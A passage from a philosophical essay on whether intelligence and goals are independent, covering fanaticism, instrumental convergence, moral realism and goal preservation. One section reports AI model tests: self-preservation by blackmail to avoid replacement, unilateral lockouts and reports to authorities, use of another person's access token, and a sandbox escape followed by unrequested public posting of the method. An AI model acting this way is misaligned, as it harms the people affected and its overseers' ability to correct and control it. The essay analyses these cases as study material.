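Only *r* looks neutral, because it doesn't depend on what the agent wants or on who would suffer. But a drop in reluctance affects some agents more than others. When *r* falls from 5 to 0, the careful organiser's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while the callous one's falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Hesitation partly substitutes for concern for the drivers, so a ministry that trains its staff not to hesitate lowers the thresholds of the callous ones most. The training makes little difference to a zealot, whose threshold was already only 0.38.

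### Fanaticism and devotion

In terms of the rule, a fanatic's certainty pushes *p* towards 1, and his hostility to outsiders removes them from *L*. Jean-Jacques Rousseau nevertheless admired the energy of fanatics, which he said "need only be better directed to produce the most sublime virtues" (quoted in Katsafanas, 2024, *What's so bad about fanaticism?*). On this view, fanaticism would be neutral, much like planning skill.

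The philosopher Heather Battaly also defends neutrality. She defines a fanatic as someone whose passion, attention and behaviour are obsessively fixed on one object, at the expense of other things he strongly wants. The object can be the abolition of slavery, a baseball team or the aims of a hate group. Quassim Cassam, by contrast, makes fanaticism bad by definition, since he requires a fanatic to have "perverted ideals".

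Katsafanas rejects both views. Against Cassam, he asks us to imagine two people who think and behave the same way, one for a good end and one for a bad one. It seems arbitrary to call only the second a fanatic. We have no separate words for stubbornness about good and bad ends, because "stubborn" describes the person rather than the goal. Against Battaly, he says her definition would count a starving man looking for food and a parent absorbed in a child as fanatics.

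His test case is John Brown, the American abolitionist. In 1856 Brown and his sons dragged five supporters of slavery from their houses and killed them with swords, and in 1859 he raided the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. Brown's cause was just, so if he was a fanatic, then fanatics can have good goals, and whatever is wrong with fanaticism must be something other than its goals.

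Katsafanas locates the fault by distinguishing fanaticism from devotion. A devoted person has a commitment that no argument would dislodge, and she is disposed to keep it that way. The commitment need not be her highest priority. Someone devoted to philosophy will still put down her book to save a life. Devotion to a cause that demands sacrifice can look much like fanaticism from outside, as it did in many abolitionists.

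A fanatic, on this account, has four features:

- He treats some value as sacred, so that he may not trade it for any amount of an ordinary value, or even consider doing so.
- He needs to treat it as sacred in order to keep his sense of who he is.
- He thinks that its sacred status is in danger if other people don't accept it.
- He identifies with a group that shares it.

The harm comes from the second and third features, which Katsafanas calls fragility. He says that they lead a fanatic to treat mere disagreement as an attack. A devoted environmentalist can accept that other people reasonably dedicate their lives to other causes, but a fanatical one cannot. Similarly, Katsafanas says, a man may put his lover first and make great sacrifices for her without being a fanatic. He moves towards fanaticism if he feels that she is diminished whenever a stranger fails to see that she is superior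 to everyone else, but he isn't a fanatic until he tries to stamp out the dissent.

Katsafanas agrees with Battaly that fanatics sometimes do more good than harm, but he says the same is true of paranoia, which is still a defect. He thinks devotion could have brought the same benefits without the intolerance, and that fanatical liberators are liable to become oppressors, as in the French Revolution. Battaly could reply that some victories require fanatics and that devotion would have been too mild. Katsafanas rightly says that she would have to argue for this, but he doesn't show that devotion would have been enough either.

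His distinction does less to show that willingness is good than it may seem, because he accepts that people can be devoted to reprehensible ideals. An expulsion organiser could listen calmly to his critics, feel no threat from them, and send the trains anyway. So one kind of extreme commitment is a defect whatever cause it serves, but another can serve good or bad causes. Being impossible to argue with is also more worrying in the second organiser than in the first.

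A fanatic's irrationality can be confined to a few beliefs that nothing will shift, so he may still plan well. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, describes Charles Freeman, a man in nineteenth-century Massachusetts who believed God was sending him messages. Freeman killed his young daughter as a test of faith and expected her to rise on the third day. When she didn't, he calmly explained that "day" in scripture has no fixed length. Katsafanas points out that this was quite clever, since people often do read the word that way. He sees the same pattern in the Islamic State, whose members reasoned carefully from their premises about whom they might enslave.

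Katsafanas also says that the chance of success plays little part in whether a fanatic persists. A fanatic may therefore use good forecasts to choose his methods but ignore them when deciding whether to act at all. This is a weakness by his own standards if he wastes men on hopeless attacks, but it also makes him hard to deter.

### Why almost any goal might favour power

So far willingness has been something that an agent brings to its goals. Some of it may come from the goals themselves. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, so that almost any goal supplies a motive to gain power. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. (A later section deals with keeping one's goals.)

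Bostrom's argument does not assume that the machine is ambitious or malicious. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more with more computers, and people might switch it off or use materials that it could turn into computers. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, but Bostrom says it would change course at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity. In terms of the rule, such a machine counts human losses as zero. With no reluctance to act either, it would act on any chance of a gain.

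Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this conflates the claim that resources would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Only the second claim predicts what a machine will do. For example, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

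Some people reply that acquiring resources would cost a superintelligence little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want to bear, so saying that an agent's costs will be low already assumes something about its desires. This is right about costs in general, but less convincing about the chance of failure, which falls as an agent becomes more skilled, whatever it wants.

Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit with decision theory. He imagines an agent, Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose certain acts. If she has *n* options, an act is "convergent" in his weak sense when her probability of choosing it is above 1/*n*. He proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each over the other. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone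 a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay her.

He does find that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

Defenders of Bostrom can point to the bias towards later choices. Money and computers often give an agent more options, and being switched off usually leaves it none. Gallow accepts that having more options and having power may overlap in particular decisions but denies that they are the same thing. A longer list of options may contain nothing anyone would call power. His result also depends on picking desires at random, which he grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument, but developers don't pick goals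 that way. Resources may be useful for far more of the machines' goals than of Sia's if developers train them on long, open-ended projects, and for far fewer if they train them on small errands.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, attacks the argument from another direction, by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. Presumably the action makes success more likely, but that requires a baseline for comparison. One proposal is to compare the action with doing nothing. Suppose a job applicant will be hired if he does nothing and rejected if he does anything else, even send an email. Doing nothing is the only way for him to get the job, yet on this proposal it can't promote his goal, because doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar faults in other baselines and concludes that an action promotes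 a goal only in comparison with some other particular action.

He illustrates the consequences with a man called Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Almost any goal gives Brett that reason, because dying would stop him from pursuing it. Nobody needs to avoid him for this unless he is likely to face that choice.

Sharadin makes the same argument about resources. He accepts that gathering extreme amounts promotes almost every goal when the alternative is gathering none. He considers this harmless because machines will seldom have only those two options, and people could ensure they have a third by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. Gathering extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but he denies that it promotes almost every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar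 as with a million.

One reply is that most of the goals a superintelligence would actually have do require extreme resources. Sharadin says that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that Bostrom can't use it anyway, because his argument is supposed to work without knowledge of the machine's goals. The second objection works against Bostrom's argument as Sharadin presents it, but someone else could still make a narrower forecast based on what developers are building.

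Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests another reply. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it could always use more resources to check. By this reasoning, a great deal of power is of some use even for modest goals. But the extra benefit may be tiny. If success is worth 10, raising its probability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 0.009, and very slight reluctance or concern for others would outweigh that. The reply therefore works best for a machine that has no reluctance and no concern for others.

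Another objection is that people have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction about AI (Arepo, 2026, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*). This is fair when someone calls any use of tools "convergent". Gallow's version is precise enough to prove things about, but he proves something much weaker than the usual slogan.

### Pinker and Alexander on the wish to dominate

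The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that fear of powerful machines confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a passage introducing his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he says that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes despots to how natural selection shaped one species of primate, not to intelligence itself. In remarks on ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power, since the two happen to occur together in humans.

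Pinker's point is close to Bostrom's own thesis. If intelligence can serve almost any goal, it can serve goals that have nothing to do with ruling anyone. This refutes the view that a clever machine must want power for its own sake, but Bostrom doesn't hold that view. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum thread about a 2022 debate, complained that Pinker had missed the other side's argument that a machine might seek power as a means to another goal.

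Pinker's second argument does oppose Bostrom. He says that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal, such as keeping people alive, would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build it and put it in charge. Calling the system stupid is only a claim about how to use the word "intelligent". The claim that no advanced society would put it in charge is a forecast about people, and if it is true, it is a much better reason not to worry.

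In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward zingers, but stood by his claim that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". He repeated his objection that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can rise without limit, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others.

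Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that his case doesn't require anything so grand. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He added that abilities tend to rise together in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is a strong answer to the objection about intelligence, and AI progress since 2022 supports it, but it leaves open what such a system would want.

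Alexander's view of motives is easier to see in AI 2027, a scenario he wrote with several others. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its darker ending, in which a superintelligence spreads factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps, then kills nearly everyone because the remaining humans have become "too much of an impediment". The machine wants the land and gives no weight to people's deaths, but it doesn't enjoy ruling them, so Pinker's remark about alpha males doesn't apply to it. Sharadin's question is still relevant, because someone has to explain why the machine's goals require the prairies and not just a moderate number of factories.

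In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports that Alexander also thinks machines can have goals their builders never intended. If so, developers who want only useful tools might still produce something else. Robbins also reports that Pinker thinks machines' need for chips and electricity that people supply will keep them in check, while Alexander thinks people will hand over control themselves. If Alexander is right, a machine wouldn't need much will to power, because it would only have to accept the control it was offered.

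### What AI models do unasked

Developers test what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. In a capability test, someone tells the model to do something, for example break into a computer network, and gives it as much help as possible to find the limit of its skill. In a propensity test, someone gives it a job in which a drastic step is possible and watches whether it takes that step. A model could do very well on the capability test and never break into anything unasked. In terms of the rule, propensity tests look for the point at which the model acts, although they can't easily show whether confidence, indifference or a lack of reluctance led it to act.

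The best-known findings come from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing that its developer, Anthropic, published in May 2025. Testers gave the model access to a command line, put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and told it to act boldly or follow its conscience. It often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one example, it found what looked like falsified drug trial results and tried to alert the authorities. Anthropic noted that earlier models had done similar things, but less readily.

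These results show how willingness to act can go wrong even when the aim is decent, though they don't show how often the model would do this in ordinary work, because the prompts invited boldness. Exposing a fraud that endangers patients is good if the fraud is real, but Anthropic warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could misfire. A model in this position sees a few files and can't call anyone to check them, so it may be far more confident than the evidence justifies, and if it was wrong, an innocent researcher would be harmed.

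The same card describes a test that bears more directly on instrumental convergence. The model, working as an assistant at an invented company, read emails saying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of trials it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails said that the new system shared its values. Testers had deliberately left it little choice except blackmail or acceptance, and when it had more options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as pleading with decision-makers. The test shows that a trained model can take ruthless steps to avoid replacement, but it is only weak evidence that survival serves almost any goal, because the model had learned from a vast amount of human writing in which characters fight to stay alive.

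Later cards describe more ordinary kinds of initiative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model was sometimes too eager in coding and computer work, and took risky steps without asking. In one case it lacked a login it needed, so it searched for an access token, found one that it knew belonged to somebody else, and used it. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which a researcher told an early version to escape from a sealed computing environment and send him a message. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

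In both cases the model was working on a task a person had given it, and neither required a wish to dominate. The persistence that makes a model useful when a program won't run also led it to cross a limit that most employees would have noticed. If a developer responds by making the model hesitate more, it will also abandon some harmless tasks. Teaching it to give proper weight to the token's owner would sacrifice fewer of those tasks, but that means changing what the model cares about.

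## Whether understanding morality would change an agent's goals

Nobody would have to teach an agent to care about other people's losses if it came to care by itself once it understood enough. This idea lies behind the most serious objection to the independence claim:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn these truths.
3. Anyone who learns them gains some motivation to act on them.
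4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent agent would not keep evil goals.

The argument's first premise is moral realism. Its premise about motivation comes from motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If the argument works, very intelligent agents cannot have evil goals, so even the possibility claim is false for them.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow because, as Bostrom pointed out, a stronger desire can outweigh moral motivation. The argument needs the stronger claim that moral knowledge motivates an agent enough to outweigh its other desires. Critics can therefore deny that there are moral truths, that intelligence is enough to find them, that finding them motivates an agent, or that this motivation outweighs the agent's other desires.

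### Aristotle on cleverness

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set, from practical wisdom, the ability to reason well about what is good for human beings. He thinks cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but a person can be clever without having it.

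Practical reasoning starts with a premise about what is best to aim at, then works out how to achieve it. Aristotle thinks that only a good person gets this premise right, because wickedness distorts people's view of what is best. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He also thinks that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, since kind instincts without reasoning can do harm, just as a strong man who can't see falls heavily.

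Aristotle makes good goals a condition of wisdom, but this doesn't support the objection, because he thinks good character comes first and makes moral knowledge possible. More cleverness doesn't produce good character. A bad man who calculates well gets what he set out to get, and Aristotle says that he has, in a sense, deliberated correctly and obtained a great evil for himself. The expulsion organiser's calculations wouldn't show him that he had started from the wrong aim.

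On this view, whether a country's skilled organisers also have good goals depends largely on how they grew up, so the correlation claim could be true in one country and false in another. Some people, however, seem to reason their way out of bad goals. A man who grew up despising a minority may read its history and change his mind. Aristotle could answer that such a man must have had some decency to begin with. But unless we can detect that decency before he changes his mind, this answer is consistent with any outcome, so we can't use it to predict who will change.

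### Korsgaard on what reflection requires

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to justify morality without assuming moral truths that exist independently of us. In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures on Human Values, she argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality, whether or not they realize it.

Korsgaard starts with self-consciousness. She says other animals simply act on their desires, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once he has asked, he can't act on the desire until he has an answer. To answer yes, he has to rely on a general principle about what counts as a reason. Korsgaard takes this from Kant, whose categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will as laws.

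Korsgaard admits that this isn't yet morality. A principle can have the form of a law and still cover only the agent's desires of the moment, his long-term interests, or the good of his nation. Which law he follows depends on what she calls his practical identity, the description of himself under which he finds his life worth living. Someone may think of herself as a mother, a doctor or a member of a church. The expulsion organiser may think of himself as the defender of his people, and feel obliged to complete the expulsion.

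Korsgaard then argues from identities of this kind to humanity in general. The organiser can ask why it matters whether he lives up to his identity. She answers that human beings need some such identity to have any reasons. If he treats his identity as important because he is a creature that needs one, he thereby treats his humanity as important too. He can't discard that more basic identity, because without it he would have no reason to do anything. She concludes that he must value his humanity if he is to act.

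A critic can question this inference. Thirst makes water worth having, but a thirsty person doesn't have to value thirst. Being human may likewise make the organiser's projects matter to him without requiring him to value being human for its own sake.

Even if the organiser has to value his own humanity, Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone doesn't commit him to valuing the humanity of the families he is expelling. He has to accept that their humanity gives *them* reasons, but he can accept this and remain permanently opposed to them. She tries to show that their reasons can also be reasons for him, using Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. To mean something by a word is to follow a rule that one could break, and she thinks this takes two parties, one to lay down the rule and one to obey it. If reasons are public in the same way, other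 people's reasons can have force for us just as their words do. However, the organiser can fully understand a family's plea, and even use it to guess where they will hide, without taking it as a reason to leave them alone.

Her argument also covers only agents that ask whether their desires are reasons. A planner that only maximises a utility function doesn't do this, so it resembles her animals in this respect, however well it plans. She doesn't predict that people who do ask will always obey the answer. "Reflection does not have irresistible power over us," she says, although it does have authority, which is why people feel guilty when they ignore it. If she is right, the organiser ought to stop, by a standard he can't reject, but he may carry on anyway.

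### Cohen's Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who responded to the lectures, raised the case of a Mafioso whose identity requires loyalty to the mob and ruthlessness to outsiders. If obligations come from the identities people endorse, he seems to have a real obligation to be ruthless. Cohen also objected that a law someone makes for himself hardly binds him, because he can repeal it.

J. David Velleman examines this exchange in "Willing the Law" (2004), reprinted in *Self to Self*. He reports that Korsgaard refused the "easy way out" of saying that the Mafioso only seems to have obligations. She thinks they are real, because endorsing a law makes it binding. But she argues that if he asked why his code mattered, he would find that its importance depended on the value of his humanity. That would commit him to the value of everyone's humanity, and so to giving up his role. To the objection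 that he could repeal the law, she answers that a person who could change his mind without a reason would never have made up his mind at all.

Velleman thinks Korsgaard's account gives up Kant's view that the balance of reasons always favours doing right. On her account, Velleman argues, the mobster's murderous desires become genuine reasons once his principles endorse them, and he can't simply swap his desires for others at the moment of action. His humanity gives him a reason to become a different kind of person, which takes time, but no direct reason against tonight's murder. So he is irrational for being someone who has such reasons, not for acting on them.

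Velleman compares him to Bernard Williams's example of a husband who treats his wife badly and does not care. This man may have no reason to be nicer to her. But he has some reason to stay married and some reason for his hostility, and Velleman holds him responsible for resolving that conflict.

Other philosophers disagree about how much Korsgaard has conceded. *Deep Reflection* defends her view, arguing that Velleman confuses his own theory of agency with hers and that one of her early papers supplies an answer to the Mafioso. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that she can't justify the standards people are supposed to use when they criticise their own identities, so the laws they make for themselves are arbitrary.

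The possibility claim holds whichever of them is right, because they can all accept that a mobster who hasn't thought his code through may be excellent at his job. Korsgaard's argument would rule out only a mobster who had reflected on his code fully and without error and still endorsed it. Several philosophers have tried to describe such a person.

### Villains who make no mistake

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare treated moral judgements as universal prescriptions. Someone who judges that he ought to expel a family must also accept that others should expel him if he were in that family's position. Most people abandon a cruel principle when they take this seriously. But Hare imagined a Nazi who learns that his own parents were Jewish and says that he and his family should go to the camps too. This fanatic makes no exception for himself, so no appeal to consistency can move him.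 Hare expected such people to be rare.

Hare's fanatic is motivated by his moral judgement, since he acts on it despite enormous harm to himself. Hare denies the premise of moral realism. He thinks a moral judgement prescribes conduct rather than describing a fact, so there is no independent moral truth for the fanatic to get wrong. A realist would say the fanatic is consistent but mistaken, as people often are about other subjects.

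In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to make the fanatic's position harder to hold. He argued that anyone who fully imagines another person's suffering acquires an equally strong wish not to suffer like that in the same position. A consistent judge then has to weigh all these wishes together. Suppose 400 families each have a wish of strength 30 not to be expelled. An organiser who fully imagined their suffering could continue only if his own desire had a strength above 12,000, and hardly anybody wants anything that much. But Hare accepted that a person can escape this reasoning by making no moral judgements at all, so the organiser could still expel the families if he stopped claiming that they *ought* to go.

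In a 1999 essay on Korsgaard's lectures, Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, his aims are consistent, and he would endorse them after any amount of reflection. Picturing his victims' pain more vividly wouldn't change his mind, because it would only help him judge how well he was doing. Korsgaard could insist that he must at least value his own humanity, but he could do that without valuing anyone else's, which she concedes is consistent.

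Sharon Street calls characters like Caligula "ideally coherent eccentrics". In her view, what people have reason to do depends on what they themselves value, so Caligula has reason to torture people. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), part of her reply is to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We can then say that torture is morally wrong and still admit that Caligula's reasons, taken together, favour it.

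This suggestion is a problem even for people who reject the rest of Street's theory. If what someone has moral reason to do can differ from what they have reason to do overall, Caligula could learn every moral truth and correctly conclude that he has no reason to care about any of them. Moral realism alone would then do little to support the objection, which would also require moral truths to give everyone reasons, including people who want nothing that morality recommends.

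Real villains are seldom perfectly coherent. Many persecutors exempt a favourite neighbour, or believe slanders they could check. Careful reflection might change the goals of many of them, which would produce some correlation between understanding and decency, but it would not change those of the most consistent fanatics.

### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon apply this dispute to AI. They say the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in different senses in its two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control. They think escaping control requires general intelligence, because a chess program that considers only the board is no threat. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts beyond the board, such as its need for electricity or the possibility of bribing its opponent.

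Müller and Cannon illustrate this wider view with two soldiers. A foot soldier solves the problem he is given. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view like the general would stop before considering its own final goal.

Their example is an imaginary, greatly improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The same people seem to suppose it couldn't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Human players have such thoughts all the time. An adult may let a child win at chess because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

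Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider an idea doesn't mean being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad in itself, because it could consider anything that people can, but it might not agree. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad in itself, and a clever machine would see that. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing everyone is bad and still ask why it should care.

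Häggström also considers four reasons why a machine might keep its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, but then it wouldn't be superintelligent. It might adopt a better goal and fail to act on it, but in AI research a system's goal is defined as what it acts to achieve. It might be able to reflect on its goal but never do so, a possibility he leaves open. Or it might reflect and decide to keep the goal, which he thinks is the usual outcome, because it would judge any new goal by its present one. This mechanism is discussed in the next section. All this reasoning serves a goal the machine already has, so in his view instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

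This is a good answer to the example of the general. An agent can be good at redefining problems and still have a terrible purpose. The general sees more of the battlefield than the foot soldier does, but she uses that wider view to win the war, and nothing in the example suggests that she would ask whether her side deserved to win.

But Häggström admits that part of his case is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a machine that maximised paperclips couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was better. Häggström replied that a machine that switched in this way would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. This reply rules out such a change by definition and, as he says, assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. That assumption would fail if there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them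 compels it to act. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It repeats the realist objection, but with moral knowledge compelling action rather than merely motivating it.

Müller and Cannon's charge therefore depends on the realist objection. Without it, a machine could have the general's breadth of view and never find a reason to give up its goal. Häggström doubts the tall order but gives it some probability, which he argues reduces the danger from AI without removing it. For example, if the tall order is 20% likely, superintelligent AI would otherwise have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and a moral machine would be harmless, then the overall risk is 8%.

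Even a moral machine might harm us. Häggström cites a passage where Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing that matters. A superintelligence that learned this would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for us as a compromise. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it. So even if the realist objection shows that a superintelligence would be good, we would need a further argument to show that it would let humans survive.

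### Knowing what is right without caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts for the sake of argument that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that a strong form of internalism is correct. He still rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral.

Dung notes that each premise is fairly popular on its own. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer must hold both views. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both could be as low as 7%, and it would be about 27% if the two opinions were unrelated. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would put the share below 27%.

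The objection depends on moral truths being independent of our attitudes and also motivating every agent that learns them, and these two claims are hard to combine. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, as facts about mountains are, it is hard to explain why simply knowing them would motivate everyone. If moral judgements instead express our attitudes, it is clear why they motivate us, but harder to explain how they could be true regardless of what anyone wants.

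Dung's main reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen to someone who learns enough. Strong internalists can accept that there could be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives wise advice but feels no inclination to follow any of it. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to keep her promises. On one account, which Dung takes from Hare, she uses "ought" in inverted commas, roughly to report what other people consider obligatory.

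A superintelligence could resemble this professor, announcing that killing is wrong and then turning everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalism implies that its announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, but Dung remarks that this is "not comforting."

His reply shows that "learn" is ambiguous. If learning a moral truth means being able to state it, explain it and apply it to new cases, intelligence may well be enough, but the professor shows that such learning need not motivate. If it means coming to make a sincere moral judgment, in the internalist's sense, then it motivates by definition, but nobody has shown that intelligence is enough to produce it. The objection looks sound only if "learn" changes meaning between premises.

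A realist could answer that the professor's knowledge is incomplete. Perhaps nobody fully understands what is wrong with cruelty without feeling moved to prevent it, just as someone who has never been in pain may not fully understand pain. A superintelligence that didn't feel moved would then lack some understanding. This is probably the realist's best defence, and it resembles Aristotle's view that only good people recognise the right goals. But an agent doesn't seem to need this understanding to plan, since the professor can predict other people's moral reactions without sharing them. If so, an agent can lack the moral feeling at any level of capability.

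Dung also mentions weaker forms of internalism. Some philosophers hold that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and many think that other desires can override this motivation. On these views, a superintelligence could sincerely judge that it was doing wrong and continue anyway.

Weak moral motivation would still have some effect. Imagine a hundred organisers who each want an expulsion, with the strength of their desires spread evenly from 0 to 10. If they all came to believe that expulsion was wrong, and this belief gave each a contrary motive of strength 2, about twenty would stop. The eighty or so who wanted it most would continue, so moral understanding would reduce the number of expulsions but not stop the fanatics.

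### How likely an intelligent agent is to be good

A moral realist who accepts that a brilliant and evil agent could exist may still think it unlikely. A few clever people deny evolution, and we can easily imagine a genius who does, but we wouldn't expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to deny it, because the reasoning it used to learn everything else would lead it to evolution too. On this view, our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is equally weak evidence that one is likely. Natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, but their general ability to reason also led them to calculus, and to the conclusion that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as pain on any other day. Mathematics, like morality, deals with things nobody can see or touch, so the realist might expect a mind that mastered mathematics to master morality as well.

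This argument is harder to refute than the one with numbered premises, because a single coherent agent like Caligula doesn't disprove it. Its weak point is the comparison with science and mathematics. A mistake in calculus eventually leads to a contradiction or a collapsed bridge, and denying evolution leads to failed predictions. Caligula's goal leads to neither contradictions nor failed predictions, so an agent that improves itself by removing them would not be prompted to correct it.

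The realist therefore has to claim that reason can also directly recognise that some ends are worthless. Perhaps it can, since nearly everyone thinks indifference to future Tuesdays is absurd. But this agreement might come from how humans evolved rather than from an insight that any intelligent mind would share.

Evidence about how minds learn would help more than further imaginary cases. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, removing a system's sensitivity to moral considerations might seriously damage its ability to solve other problems. Dung replies that an agent can be good at recognising what is right and have no wish to do it. That is enough to defend the possibility claim, but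 it doesn't show that the combination is common, since whatever teaches an agent to notice other people's interests might also teach it to care about them.

Dung says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would take proof that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn particular abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a system for whatever they choose, gives some reason to doubt that agents need such goals. But he leaves open whether a system could acquire all of a superintelligence's abilities no matter what it was rewarded for. Aaronson's argument that the best German scientists mostly despised Nazism is evidence about people on the same general question, and a later section examines it.

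These arguments don't refute the possibility claim. Refuting it would require showing that moral truths exist, that intelligence alone leads to sincere judgements about them, and that those judgements override every contrary desire. Realists also don't specify how intelligent an agent must be, so they can always dismiss a highly intelligent but immoral agent as not intelligent enough.

The correlation claim is less certain. Reflection can remove the false beliefs and inconsistencies that support many cruel goals, and people who sincerely judge an act wrong usually feel at least some reluctance to do it. So a modest link between understanding and good goals is plausible, at least among agents that make sincere moral judgements, but it would give little support to the practical claim. A ministry that trained only recruits who understood why expulsion is wrong would still have to find out whether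 they cared. It couldn't do this with a written exam, because someone like the professor of ethics could get full marks without caring.

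## Whether goals survive reflection and self-modification

An agent that starts with a cruel goal can lose it later. If this tended to happen as agents learned more or modified themselves, the most capable agents would usually have better goals than the rest. The correlation claim would then be false even if the possibility claim were true. Bostrom expects agents to keep their final goals, because having a goal gives an agent a reason to protect it.

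### Why an agent would protect its goals

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Suppose someone offers the vaccination organiser a pill that would make her indifferent to children's health and devoted to collecting stamps. She foresees that she would collect many stamps and vaccinate nobody. She judges that future by what she wants today, so she refuses. The expulsion organiser would refuse a pill that made him love the minority for the same reason.

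The argument covers only final goals, so either organiser will still stop wanting lorries once a railway opens. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping final goals may matter more than survival. If a program can copy itself, deleting one copy does little to hinder its goals, provided the other copies have the same goals.

Everything depends on which goals the agent uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models an agent whose actions affect the world and also select the utility function it will have at the next step. Such an agent could add up the value of its future in two ways:

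Judging by present goals: *V* = Σ U₀(*s*ₜ)

Judging by later goals: *V* = Σ Uₜ(*s*ₜ)

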